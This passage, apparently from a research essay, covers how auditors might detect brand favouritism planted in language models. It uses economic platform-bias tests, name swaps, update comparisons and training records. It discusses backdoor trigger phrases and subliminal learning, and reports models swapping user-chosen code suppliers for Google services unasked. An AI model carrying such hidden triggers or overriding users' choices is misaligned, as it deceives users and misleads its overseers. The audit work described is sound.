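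The auditor would also have to check that the products look equally good to the model. Chu and Hou added a made-up claim of clinical evidence to an invented brand's description, and the brand then won 73% of comparisons with otherwise identical products. They calculate that the claim had the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars. A few words of marketing in one description could therefore hide a planted preference or produce a false sign of one.

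### Favouring the developer's own products

An auditor might first suspect a planted preference when a model favours its developer's products, because the developer has an obvious reason to promote them. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models recommended it in 15%. That 77-point gap is far larger than the tilts an auditor would find hard to detect.

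Google's models recommended Google Search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did, so the same pattern did not hold for Google's other products. If Google had wanted to plant a preference, these products would have been natural choices, since people already associate them with the company and would be unlikely to notice a few extra recommendations. The result doesn't rule out favouritism elsewhere, but it suggests that a developer's commercial interests are a poor guide to what its models recommend.

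Part of the 92% may come from how models respond to information about their own identity. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of positive and negative words, and asked them to write one of the names after each word. The table shows how often GPT-4o's pairings favoured GPT.

| How the researchers used GPT-4o | Pairings that favoured GPT over Gemini |
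|---|---|
| Through the ChatGPT website | 98% |
| Through the developer interface, with no statement of identity | 53% |
| Through the developer interface, told that it was ChatGPT | 94% |
| Through the developer interface, told that it was Gemini | 0.2% |

The website presumably included hidden instructions telling the model that it was ChatGPT. Without such a statement, GPT-4o's choices were split almost evenly. When the researchers told it that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini almost every time. Models told that they were Kingo, an invented model, also strongly favoured Kingo, so the effect doesn't depend on what a model learned about the company in training.

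An auditor who tests a model with blank instructions could therefore miss a preference that every ordinary user encounters. The weights make the model tend to favour whatever it identifies with, but the instructions supply that identity. Auditors can check for this effect by changing the stated identity. If an assistant still favoured OpenAI's products after being told it was Gemini, a preference for its assigned identity could not explain the result.

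Pairing words is very different from giving shopping advice, although Lehr and colleagues also found self-preference when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies. In a more practical audit, *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing AI products for tasks such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with benchmark scores. On average, the models ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the scores would justify, equivalent to moving the product up one place in every fifth ranking. OpenAI's models showed the strongest effect.

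Models may also favour the AI industry as a whole. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for a leaning towards AI in ranked recommendations and salary estimates. If models from every developer shared this leaning, comparing them would not reveal it.

### National favourites

Researchers have also found that models favour some countries' products. An early study, *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (2024), reported that models associated global brands with positive qualities and local brands with negative ones. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ChoiceEval, a test that uses realistic questions from different kinds of consumer, such as those on a budget or those who care most about the environment.

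The researchers put 2,070 questions on ten topics to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in March 2025 and took the top five recommendations from each answer. They compared how often companies or places from different regions appeared. The table converts their results into the typical number of American recommendations for each recommendation from the other region. A value of 1 means both regions appeared equally often.

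| Topic and comparison | Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars, US and Asia | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Running shoes, US and Europe | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Running shoes, US and Asia | 6.8 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| Smartphones, US and Asia | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The American models generally favoured American companies and places more strongly than the Chinese model DeepSeek did. But a preference for the developer's own country doesn't explain all of these results, because DeepSeek also favoured American electric cars over Asian ones, and its preference for American running shoes over Asian ones was the strongest of the three. DeepSeek recommended Tesla in 89% of its answers about electric cars, although the Chinese company BYD was the world's largest seller.

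A shared source of training text could explain this better than national loyalty could. American brands appear often in English-language writing, and the researchers asked all their questions in English. They have no direct evidence of the cause, because none of the three developers disclosed enough about its training data.

Rienecker and colleagues checked some of their results against outside figures. Of the ten best-selling running-shoe brands, four were from the United States, three from Europe and three from Asia, which doesn't match the models' recommendations. Other comparisons are less persuasive. For weekend trips, the researchers compared the models' suggestions with a list of the cities that international travellers visit most, but someone asking in English about a weekend away may well be an American looking for somewhere nearby.

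Whether an audit finds favouritism could easily depend on which outside figures it uses for comparison. Sales figures include cheap shoes that a model might reasonably leave out of an answer about the best ones, and a global ranking may include brands the user can't buy locally.

### Suppliers in generated code

When a model writes a program, it often has to choose a company's service to do part of the work. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) studied these choices in seven models that newer versions have since replaced. They asked the models to write programs for 30 situations, such as sending email or converting speech to text. Google was the most common supplier overall, and in the speech-recognition programs the models used its services more than 78% of the time.

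Market share explained some choices but not others. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market, and the models used it in more than 30% of their cloud-hosting programs. Microsoft had 23% of the market but appeared in only 2% of the programs. These results came from seven models made by different companies, most of which would have had no obvious reason to plant a preference against Microsoft, though an auditor might suspect one from the figures alone.

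The results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash were more suspicious. In 15 situations where Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offered a suitable service, it preferred Google in eight, while most of the other models preferred Amazon more often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Google may have included high-quality examples using its own services in the training data. Such examples could produce a preference even if the people who chose them only wanted to teach the model to program.

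The models also replaced services that users had chosen. One of the researchers asked Gemini to fix a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool, and received a version that used a paid Google service. In a larger test, the researchers gave the models programs to fix, translate or extend, and the models replaced the original supplier without being asked in 2% of cases. Google was the most common replacement, with 14.9% of the changes, and Microsoft was the supplier most often replaced.

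A replacement of this kind is easier to establish than a favourable recommendation, because the auditor knows what the user's program contained and can see the change in a single answer. The auditor can't tell from that answer why the model made the change. Translating a program into another language, for example, may require a different service, and this was one of the tasks with the most replacements. Models that only had to add tests to a program replaced the supplier in 0.3% of cases.

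### How much a preference reveals about planting

These results make a brand preference weak evidence that anyone planted it. A rule from probability theory, Bayes' theorem, shows how weak:

odds of planting after the observation = odds before × (chance of the observation if planted ÷ chance of it if not planted)

Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a planted preference for brand A, and that all such models recommend it more often than its market share would suggest, as do 30% of models without a planted preference. Finding that a model recommends brand A this often then multiplies the odds of planting by only 3.3, raising the probability from one in 1,000 to about one in 300.

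A response to a secret phrase can be much stronger evidence that a preference was planted. Suppose instead that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor that makes it recommend brand A whenever a particular meaningless phrase appears, and that one unaltered model in 100,000 would do the same by chance. Seeing the response would multiply the odds of a backdoor by 100,000, raising its probability from 0.1% to about 99%. These figures are invented, but an unaltered model is much less likely to link a brand to a meaningless phrase than to favour the brand in general.

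A larger preference is not necessarily more likely to have been planted. Anthropic's models recommended Claude far more often than other companies' models did, and known brands won every comparison between identical skincare products. There is no evidence that either preference was planted. The likelihood of planting depends on how often unaltered models show a preference of the same kind and size.

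The phrase also has to be arbitrary. In Parikh's study, changing "name" to "recommend" in the prompt changed the answer from Nike to Brooks, although nobody had planted a trigger. Chu and Hou cite a 2025 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which replacing words with synonyms changed the probability of a brand recommendation by up to 78%. An auditor who tries thousands of phrases will probably find some that favour brand A in an unaltered model. A phrase found in a leaked document before anyone tested it would be far more convincing evidence of a planted trigger, especially if it had no effect on the reference model.

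## Can a test separate favouritism from a judgment of quality?

Tests can help answer this question but rarely settle it. One kind estimates how far a model favours a brand beyond what price and measured quality explain. Another checks whether buyers who follow the model's advice end up worse off. Economists developed both to find out whether platforms such as Amazon rank certain products too high. An AI auditor can also change the brand name on a product description and see whether the model's choice changes. With any of these methods, an auditor who lacks information about the products or their buyers can mistake good advice for favouritism, or miss favouritism.

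### What counts as a biased ranking

Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, judge a ranking by how much buyers and sellers gain from it. Consumer surplus is the total value buyers get from products beyond what they pay, and seller surplus is what sellers earn above their costs. They call a ranking biased if, by favouring some group of products, it yields a lower weighted sum of the two surpluses than another ranking could.

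Suppose one order of products gives buyers $100 of surplus and sellers $60, and another gives buyers $90 and sellers $75. A platform that puts most weight on buyers would choose the first, and one that puts more weight on sellers would choose the second. Neither choice is biased. A third order, with the platform's own products at the top, gives buyers $88 and sellers $70. The second order is better for both sides, so no weighting can justify the third.

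Reimers and Waldfogel express this as a score by which the platform ranks each product:

score = κ₁ × ln(price) + κ₂ × appeal + ψ × own

Appeal is how much buyers would like the product at its price, regardless of its position on the list. "Own" is 1 for products in the favoured group and 0 for the rest. If κ₁ is zero, the platform ranks by appeal alone, which is best for buyers. If κ₁ equals κ₂, the ranking comes very close to maximising sellers' revenue. The last term represents favouritism, so ψ is zero for an unbiased platform.

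Shops have always promoted their own brands, and Reimers and Waldfogel accept that few people object when a supermarket does it. They treat whether a bias exists and whether it does enough harm to justify a ban as separate questions.

The definition may be too lenient for AI assistants. A chatbot that steered everyone towards expensive vacuum cleaners, whatever the brand, could pass as unbiased because sellers would gain what buyers lost. Many users would call that disloyal. An auditor who thinks an assistant should serve only its user would require a κ₁ of zero.

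### Accounting for measured quality

The conditioning-on-observables test asks whether a favoured product still ranks higher than others with the same price and measured quality. For an AI assistant, the auditor can use recommendation rates in place of ranks and fit this equation to the data:

recommendation rate = a + b × brand A + c × rating + d × price + error

The variable "Brand A" is 1 for brand A's products and 0 for all others, so its coefficient b is brand A's lead over products with the same rating and price. The auditor interprets this lead as favouritism.

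A model might recommend brand A's vacuum cleaners 10 percentage points more often than rival machines at the same price. If brand A's better customer ratings explain 6 of those points, the auditor finds that b, the unexplained part of the gap, is 4 points.

But the auditor has no data on reliability, which the model may have learned about from repair forums and magazine tests. The full equation would have another term, e × reliability. Let Δ be brand A's average advantage in reliability over rivals with the same rating and price. Each machine's reliability then consists of a part that rating and price predict, the advantage Δ if the machine is brand A's, and a remainder unrelated to any of these. Putting this into the full equation and collecting the terms that contain brand A gives

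coefficient the auditor finds = b + e × Δ

Suppose reliability is the percentage of machines that still work after five years, and each extra point of it raises the recommendation rate by 0.5 points. The auditor's result of 4 could then come from any of these situations:

| Brand A's reliability advantage | Coefficient the auditor finds | True favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 4 | 0 |
| None | 4 | 4 |
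| −8 points | 4 | 8 |

In the first row, the model rewards durability and favours no brand. In the last, brand A's machines break down more often than their ratings suggest, and the test finds only half of the favouritism. Collecting more answers would not help the auditor distinguish the three cases, because the data would look the same in all of them.

Reimers and Waldfogel used simulated markets to demonstrate this problem. The platform had data on two attributes of each product, but the researcher testing it had data on only one. In one scenario, the platform strongly favoured its own products. In another, it was unbiased, but its products tended to be better on the attribute the researcher could not see. In both scenarios, the platform's products had an average rank of 14 out of 50.

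The test gave the right answer in 78% of all simulations, but in only 13% of those with no bias. The second figure is less bad than it sounds, because Reimers and Waldfogel tried seven strengths of association between ownership and hidden quality, and only one was zero. The test therefore succeeded about as often as it had a fair chance, which was one time in seven. Whether real products resemble the other six cases depends on how much the auditor has left out.

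Comparing the suspect model with an unaltered reference model can remove much of the problem. If brand A's coefficient is 4 in the reference model and 7 in the suspect, hidden reliability can explain the extra 3 points only if the suspect has more information about reliability or gives it more weight. The comparison still can't show whether brand A's quality justified the original 4 points.

### Accounting for what happens to buyers

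The outcome-based test uses results, so it doesn't need a separate measure of quality. If an assistant ranks products by how well they serve buyers, products it puts in the same position should do about equally well. If brand A does worse than other products in that position, the assistant has probably ranked it too high. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel describe the opposite case in their work on music playlists, in which a platform is biased against a type of product if that type succeeds more than others the platform had rated equally.

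Reimers and Waldfogel use sales as the outcome and compare products with the same rank after accounting for price. Haupt (2026), in *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, argues that such tests address the right question when researchers can estimate cause and effect, namely whether the platform would give the same position to a comparable product from another company. Comparability here depends on what buyers' choices reveal about their preferences, as well as on the features a researcher can list.

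An auditor of shopping advice could use returns or buyer satisfaction instead. Suppose buyers return 9% of the brand A machines that an assistant recommended first, and 6% of the other machines it recommended first. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 1,210 purchases of each kind, by the formula for comparing two rates. If one recommendation in 50 leads to a purchase, the auditor would need about 60,000 first-place recommendations of each kind. The company that runs the assistant may not know who bought or returned anything, so the auditor would probably need a retailer's records too.

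In the simulations, the outcome-based test was right 98% of the time and never found a bias in the wrong direction. But the simulated markets obeyed the test's main assumption, that a better rank raises every product's sales by the same proportion. Real markets may not, and several things can mislead the test:

- **Different buyers.** If the assistant mostly recommends brand A to pet owners, hair may clog its machines more often. A higher return rate would then reflect who bought them.
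- **Price.** Buyers may expect more of an expensive machine and return it for faults they would forgive in a cheap one.
- **The recommendation itself.** Warm praise can sell a mediocre product, so a favoured brand may sell well at its rank because the assistant described it generously. Praise can also raise hopes that the machine disappoints, which would increase returns.
- **Timing.** A machine that fails after three years looks fine in a record of returns within 30 days.

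Averages can also hide a small tilt. The tilted assistant from the first section recommends brand A in 34% of answers, compared with about 30% without the tilt. Suppose buyers return 5% of the machines they would have been recommended anyway and 12% of those recommended because of the tilt. Brand A's average return rate is then (30 × 5% + 4 × 12%) / 34, or 5.8%. If buyers return 6% of other brands' machines, brand A still looks slightly better, although the tilt has led some people to a worse product.

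To find the damage, the auditor has to look at recommendations where brand A only narrowly beat a rival. With grey-box access, they could select answers in which the model gave the two brands nearly equal probabilities. An operator could also randomise the order of acceptable products for a small share of users, so that similar buyers saw brand A and its rivals in similar positions.

The two tests can give conflicting results even with perfect data, because they measure different things. Suppose the model knows nothing about reliability and favours brand A for no good reason, but brand A's machines happen to last longer. The first test would correctly detect favouritism, even though the second would correctly show that buyers did not suffer from it.

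### What the tests found on real platforms

Reimers and Waldfogel applied both tests to three datasets. The first covered the Kindle Daily Deal, a ranked list of about 50 discounted e-books that Amazon promotes each day, some of which it publishes itself. The second came from hotel searches on Expedia in 2013. Expedia owns no hotels, so they tested whether it treated chains differently from independent hotels. The third was Spotify's New Music Friday playlists from 2017. The major record labels own substantial stakes in Spotify, which had raised suspicions that it favoured their songs.

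| Group of products | Rank compared with similar products | Outcome compared with products at the same rank |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own e-books | 5.2 positions better | 50% fewer copies sold |
| Chain hotels on Expedia | 0.6 positions worse | 0.8 percentage points more likely to receive a booking |
| Major-label songs on Spotify | 1.2 positions better | About 1.5 times as many streams |

Both tests suggest that Amazon favoured its own books, but they give different estimates of how much. Amazon's books had an average position of 17.5, compared with 26.5 for other publishers' books, but sold fewer than half as many copies. Using a fuller model of what buyers and the platform wanted, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that Amazon's books would have averaged about 41st place without bias. The difference is nearly 24 positions, far more than the 5.2 from the first test. One explanation is that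 buyers liked the books less than their ratings and past sales suggested, as in the last row of the vacuum-cleaner table. The researchers estimated that the bias reduced buyers' surplus by 3.3% and revenue by 5.3%.

But the sales data might exaggerate the bias. They were estimates based on Amazon's bestseller ranks, and it is unclear whether they separated purchases from loans through Kindle Unlimited, a subscription service. Nearly all of Amazon's own titles were available through the service, compared with only some of the others. If the data undercounted loans, Amazon's books would seem less popular than they were.

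Both tests indicate that Expedia ranked chains slightly too low. The outcome-based estimate is about 1.8 positions, roughly three times the estimate from the other test. Expedia had shown hotels in random order in 121,545 of the 399,342 searches, so the researchers could measure how much a better position by itself increases bookings.

The tests give opposite results for Spotify. Major-label songs ranked higher than their measured features warranted, which suggests bias in their favour. But they also attracted more listeners than other songs at the same rank, which suggests that Spotify should have placed them about four positions higher.

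Reimers and Waldfogel see such conflicts as a reason to distrust the conditioning-on-observables test. But the outcome-based test could equally be wrong here. Major labels can advertise a song outside Spotify, which would increase its streams at any rank. The researchers also had stream counts only for songs in a country's daily top 200, and assigned the lowest observed count to all the others. They caution that their estimates are more an illustration of the method than a measure of actual bias.

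### The same product from different sellers

One way to control for quality that can't be observed is to compare a product with itself. Amazon and outside firms often sell the identical item, and Amazon features one of them at a time as the default seller. In *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2024) followed 2,276 products in Germany, France and the UK for 242 days. They measured how prominently each product appeared in Amazon's search results when Amazon was the default seller and when another firm was.

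Among British bestsellers, listings from Amazon were 38.6% more visible on average. When the researchers compared each product only with itself and accounted for price, delivery, ratings and sales, the figure was −4.0%, which was within the range of chance. They found a statistically significant advantage for Amazon in only one of eight samples, French bestsellers, where it was 4.9%. If Amazon had favoured no listings, eight independent tests would still have had about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one significant result in either direction.

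Comparing offers for the same product rules out hidden differences in product quality, but not hidden differences in seller quality. Jürgensmeier and Skiera checked how much an omitted attribute could matter by inventing two that were associated with visibility. Amazon's estimated advantage was 1.6% without either attribute. It fell to −12% when they added one on which Amazon did better than other sellers, and rose to 32% when they added one on which it did worse. Their finding of almost no favouritism therefore holds only if Amazon has no important weakness that they failed to measure. They consider such a weakness unlikely, given Amazon's reputation for delivery and customer service.

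The researchers also compared Amazon Basics, the company's own brand, with similar products that only one outside firm sold. Amazon Basics products were 46% to 49.5% less visible than their measured attributes warranted. The outcome-based test showed a disadvantage only in France. They suggest that Amazon may have held back its most recognisable brand to avoid criticism, while promoting it through sponsored results, where it was 2.9 times as visible as its competitors.

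Another explanation is that some of the measured attributes were results of favouritism. Amazon Basics products had about 4.5 times as many reviews as their competitors, so the test predicted that they would rank higher. If Amazon had promoted them heavily in earlier years, some of those reviews would exist only because of that promotion. AI auditors face the same risk. After a popular assistant has recommended brand A for a year, the brand will have more sales and reviews, and a test that treats these as signs of merit will miss part of the favouritism that produced them.

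Other researchers have found signs that Amazon favours its own brands. Jürgensmeier and Skiera cite a 2023 study by Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay, in which Amazon's results for some search terms ranked its own brands above rivals with similar prices, ratings and delivery. The two findings are compatible, because favouritism limited to certain searches could have too small an effect to notice across a whole marketplace.

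Reimers and Waldfogel also report Waldfogel's finding that Amazon's brands fell about 10 positions in its search results after the European Union designated the company a "gatekeeper" in September 2023. Their prices did not change relative to those of other products. That many products are unlikely to have become worse at once, so the drop shows that Amazon could change their ranks for reasons unrelated to merit. It doesn't show which ranking was fair. Amazon may have stopped favouring its brands, or it may have started ranking them lower than they deserved.

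### Changing only the name

Auditors of language models can swap the brand name on an otherwise identical product page, which creates the comparison that economists had to search for. Any consistent difference in the page's rank then comes from the name. Researchers have long studied hiring discrimination in a similar way, by putting different names on the same CV.

A model may prefer whichever page comes first, so Monaco and colleagues rotated the pages through every position equally often. They also replaced product names, technologies and web addresses that could have given the brand away. Models asked to guess the brand from a page without names were still right 38% of the time. A model that recognises a brand behind an invented name may still favour it, which would make the name's effect look smaller than it is. However, the researchers found no relationship between how often models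 recognised a page and how much its real name helped it. They also checked whether a page given another real brand's name lost rank because its text did not match that name, but the loss was only 0.08 positions and not statistically significant.

Monaco and colleagues' criterion is that equal content should receive equal rank, so it treats the advantage of real names over invented ones as a bias. One strong objection is that names carry information. Suppose 5% of brand A's machines fail within five years, compared with 12% of machines from unknown companies. Brand A's page and an unknown company's page both promise a five-year warranty and quick repairs. Brand A has a record of keeping such promises, while the unknown company might not exist in five years. A careful human adviser would choose brand A, and the criterion would count that choice as unfair.

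Jürgensmeier and Skiera distinguish protected attributes, which should not affect a recommendation, from unprotected ones, which may. In hiring, an applicant's race is protected even if an employer believes it predicts something. Nobody has argued that vacuum-cleaner brands should be protected in the same way, and some buyers evidently want brand to count. When Jürgensmeier and Skiera surveyed 300 British online shoppers, 28% said that a product's brand influences their choices, compared with 9% for the identity of the seller.

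There is also a good argument for the criterion. A new company can't have a long record, however good its product is, and Monaco and colleagues point out that a brand could lose rank simply because it started after the model was trained. What a model associates with a name also comes from what people have written, which may reflect advertising more than repair records. Someone who wants new companies to have a fair chance could reasonably prefer a rule that ignores names, even if buyers sometimes get slightly worse advice.

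A test can partly settle the dispute. An auditor could add the same independent failure rates and repair times to both pages. If the model had been using the brand name as a clue to reliability, the name should matter much less once both pages include these figures. If brand A's advantage stays the same, reliability is a poor explanation for it, although the model might distrust the figures on the unknown brand's page.

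The auditor could also measure the name's effect for 20 established brands and compare the results with independent repair records. If models generally gave more credit to brands with better records, that would support the idea that names carry information. If brand A got far more credit than brands with equally good records, the difference would need another explanation. Brand A might still be better in some way the repair records don't capture, so the comparison would reduce the problem of omitted quality but not eliminate it.

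A name swap therefore shows how much a model's choice depends on the name, but the auditor needs other evidence to decide whether that is too much.

### When several answers are defensible

Favouritism is hardest to prove when the products are about equally good. Suppose a tester scores three vacuum cleaners that cost the same:

| | Suction | Quietness | Ease of repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
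| Brand A | 8 | 7 | 6 | 21 |
| Brand B | 6 | 8 | 7 | 21 |
| Brand C | 7 | 6 | 8 | 21 |

Someone with thick carpets should probably buy a vacuum from brand A, someone with a sleeping baby one from brand B, and someone who hates throwing things away one from brand C. If a user mentions none of this, all three are reasonable recommendations. If the model recommends brand A for its suction, that reason is true and relevant, but it could have given an equally good reason for either of the others. Its explanation therefore doesn't show whether it chose brand A because of the suction or chose brand A first and then found a reason.

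Both economic tests are weak here. Even a small difference that the conditioning-on-observables test doesn't measure could justify choosing brand A every time. The outcome-based test relies on returns and satisfaction, which can't show whether the choice was favouritism because buyers are about equally happy with all three machines. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, for example, active promotion changed what people chose but made no clear difference to how many kept their book.

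By Reimers and Waldfogel's definition, favouring brand A in an exact tie may not be bias. If the products are equally appealing and earn their makers the same profit, swapping them changes neither consumer nor producer surplus. But brand B loses every sale that brand A gains. Whether this matters depends on whether an assistant owes anything to sellers, or only to its user. A user who had asked for independent advice might also object to secret favouritism, even if it cost them nothing.

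A pattern across many near-ties can still show that the model favours a brand name. An auditor can describe two machines, one with strong suction and one that runs quietly, and ask the model to choose between them twice, swapping the brand names the second time. A model that consistently favours suction will choose brand A once and brand B once. If it chooses brand A both times, praising its suction in one answer and its quietness in the other, each answer is defensible alone, but a fixed preference for suction or quietness can't explain both.

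One such pair proves little, because a model that chose at random would pick brand A twice in a quarter of pairs. It would also pick brand B twice in a quarter of pairs, so the auditor should compare the two counts. Suppose 200 pairs give these results:

| Choices in the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Brand A both times | 72 |
| One of each | 96 |
| Brand B both times | 32 |

The model chose brand A in 240 of 400 answers, or 60%. If names made no difference, a gap at least as large as 72 to 32 would occur less than once in 5,000 audits. The auditor doesn't need to know which machine is better or find any bad answers, but does need to test varied products and, as Chu and Hou's trials showed, equally well-known rivals.

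The model could still lean towards brand A for several reasons. It might have learned that brand A honours its warranties, which is a good reason to choose it when the descriptions are equally attractive. It might have picked up the leaning from years of brand A's advertising, or someone might have trained it to choose brand A in close cases. Running the same 200 pairs on the unaltered model would help. If that model also chose brand A in 60% of answers, the leaning was probably there before anyone altered the model.

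## What would show that a leaning was put there on purpose?

Proof of intent usually has to come from the developer's contracts, messages and training records. Tests of the model can only rule out innocent explanations. They may rule out nearly all of them for a backdoor, but they usually leave several for a leaning towards a brand. Some laws remove the need to prove intent by forbidding favouritism or undisclosed payment whatever the company intended.

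### Innocent explanations

A backdoor is harder to explain innocently than a general tilt toward a brand, because the explanation must also account for why a meaningless phrase is linked to the brand.

But triggers can also arise by accident. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that certain odd strings, including the Reddit username "SolidGoldMagikarp", made some of OpenAI's GPT-3 models give bizarre answers. The likely cause was that each string had its own token, but that token rarely appeared in the models' training data. An accidental trigger that favors a brand could look more suspicious. For example, a string that seems meaningless to an auditor might be an old discount code that appeared beside brand A's name on thousands of web pages. Auditors should therefore search for the string on the web and in any training data they can get before they call it a planted trigger.

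A leaning can also be too specific to be a coincidence. Suppose that 20 companies make vacuum cleaners and five of them pay a shopping site for promotion. After an update, exactly those five rise in an assistant's recommendations. There are 15,504 ways to pick five companies from 20, so chance is a poor explanation, provided that the auditor had the list of five before running the test. But the result could still be unintended. The model could have learned to favor the five companies by training on the shopping site's pages, which gave them more space. The auditor could then ask whether those pages were in the training data and who put them there.

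### Comparing two models across an update

Two shops run assistants on the same open model, each with its own fine-tuning. Both shops then switch to a new version of the model. An auditor suspects one shop of favouring brand A and uses the other as the reference. Before and after the switch, the auditor asks both assistants the same questions, which involve choosing between two nearly equal products, and swaps the products' brand names half the time. An assistant that ignored the names would choose brand A about 50% of the time.

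| | Before the update | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 51% | 62% | +11 points |
| Reference | 50% | 54% | +4 points |

The auditor subtracts one change from the other:

(62 − 51) − (54 − 50) = 7 points

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. The reference assistant's 4-point change estimates the effect of the supplier's new version on both assistants, and the remaining 7 points are what changed in the suspect alone. The subtraction also removes any constant gap between the two. This is useful if the gap is innocent, but it also hides any tilt that was already present before the first test.

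The method needs more answers than comparing only the two updated assistants, because it uses four rates that each vary by chance. If the answers are independent, detecting a 7-point difference takes about 1,570 answers from each assistant at each date, compared with about 770 from each updated assistant for the simpler comparison.

The 7-point gap shows that the assistants diverged. It is evidence of planting only if the reference assistant received everything the suspect did except the suspected change, and this condition can fail in several ways.

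| What really happened | Change in suspect | Change in reference | Result | Planted in suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect's owner planted a tilt | +11 | +4 | 7 | 7 |
| The supplier planted a tilt in the new version | +11 | +11 | 0 | 7 |
| The suspect's owner added honest repair records | +11 | +4 | 7 | 0 |
| The reference's owner planted a tilt against brand A | +4 | −3 | 7 | 0 |

When the reference shares the tilt, the auditor finds nothing. A second reference built on another supplier's model could expose the tilt, since brand A would have risen by 11 points in the first two assistants and probably by less in the third. Several references would also help with the last case, because the altered one would differ from the others.

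New product information is harder to rule out as the cause. The auditor could ask the old and new versions of the suspect model how often brand A's machines break down. If only the new version's answers match the repair records, the update added that information. The auditor could then repeat the comparison, stating the same failure rates in every question, as with the name swaps. If the 7-point difference shrinks towards zero, the repair records probably explain it.

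### Timing, payment and ownership

A sudden rise in the leaning between two versions, measured with search off and instructions left blank, shows that something in the weights changed. Developers change many things in one update, so the timing alone is little help in explaining why the leaning rose.

The timing looks more damning if the developer had just signed an agreement with brand A, but a developer that updates its assistant every month will always release an update within a month of signing anything. Suppose it has agreements with 50 of the 500 brands it recommends, and 25 of the 500 rise noticeably in a typical update for ordinary reasons. Two or three of those 25 would be partners by chance. Developers may also seek out partners whose products were already becoming popular.

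A repeated pattern would be stronger evidence. If partners' brands rose after their own agreements began and fell after those agreements ended, while other brands did neither, coincidence would be very unlikely. But the cause could still be something other than secret favouritism. Partners might have supplied detailed product data, in which case the assistant would have had more information about their products while the agreements lasted.

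An auditor can use ownership to test whether quality explains a leaning. A parent company might own a vacuum-cleaner brand, a coffee brand, an insurer and five other unrelated businesses. If the suspect model favours the parent's brand more than the reference model does in all eight categories, quality would have to explain eight separate advantages. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, all eight would favour the parent once in 256 times. A sale would provide an even better test. If the parent sold the coffee brand and the next version of the model stopped favouring it, although the coffee hadn't changed, that would suggest the leaning depended on who owned the brand.

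Even then, ownership might matter for a legitimate reason, such as a shared delivery network that buyers like. Haupt allows ownership to influence a ranking, but only through its effect on how well the product is predicted to serve the user. Experiments by Lehr and colleagues suggest that a model may also favour its developer's products because it has been told who made it. Such patterns can be uneven. In Parikh's figures, Anthropic's models strongly favoured Claude, while Google's models did not favour Chrome or Google Search.

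### Training records and internal documents

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. If the developer provides one from each stage, the auditor can ask them all the same near-tie questions and find the stage at which the leaning appeared. This narrows the search to particular data, instructions and staff, but it doesn't establish intent. In Parikh's study, for example, preference training produced large brand shifts with almost no relevant brand examples in the data.

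The developer can test this further by returning to the checkpoint before the rise and repeating the training stage without the suspected data. If the leaning is absent from several such runs but appears in several runs with the data, the data caused it. Outsiders can rarely do this because they have neither the data nor the intermediate checkpoint.

Grading instructions are the written criteria that people or judge models use to decide which of two answers is better. An instruction to prefer answers that name brand A would be nearly conclusive evidence that the leaning was deliberate. An instruction to prefer products with at least 10,000 reviews would also help brand A if the brand were well established, but it could be an honest attempt to avoid unreliable products. The messages of the people who wrote the instruction might be the only evidence of their intent.

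Internal documents are the best evidence of purpose, but they don't show that a plan worked. An employee might promise brand A's maker that the model will favor the brand, then fail to make it do so. An investigator therefore also needs measurements of the model's behavior. A lack of documents proves little, particularly if whoever planted the leaning was a contractor or an employee secretly working for an outside company.

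A company can also deliberately keep a tilt that began by accident. Suppose an auditor reports a 4-point tilt toward brand A, the developer confirms it, and a manager decides to leave it in place because brand A's maker is a good customer. An auditor can gather evidence of such a choice by reporting a tilt, keeping proof that the developer received the report, and testing later versions.

The European Commission reasoned similarly when it fined Google in July 2026 for favouring its own services in search results. According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026), the Commission found that Google's parent company, Alphabet, "could not have been unaware" of the breach. It cited the clear wording of the law, its repeated exchanges with the company, and a June 2024 submission in which Alphabet had proposed removing the designs in question.

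### What the weights add

An auditor who has a model's weights has a copy that doesn't change. The provider of a hosted assistant can alter it between tests, and may then say that the version the auditor tested no longer exists. The auditor can also compute a hash of the downloaded weights, a short code that would almost certainly differ if any part of the file did. The developer, a court and a second auditor can use the hash to confirm that they are all testing the same model.

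They can then repeat the near-tie questions as often as they like, read the probabilities directly, and compare the model with its base, as Distill to Detect requires. The hash also helps identify suspects. If the tilted copy's hash doesn't match that of the developer's official release, somebody may have altered the model after publication.

The weights don't contain the developer's reasons. A developer who was paid to add a leaning and one who carelessly mixed training data could, in principle, produce identical weights. The weights also don't include the instructions and search system that an operator adds to a commercial assistant. Auditors often lack a version of the model without the leaning to compare against, because many developers publish only the finished model, or a base model that may have acquired the leaning in pretraining.

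### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A model can have a hidden leaning even if its training data looks clean, because one model can pass a trait to another through text that never mentions it. This is called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned "student" models on the numbers alone, and the students sometimes named the cat as their favourite animal.

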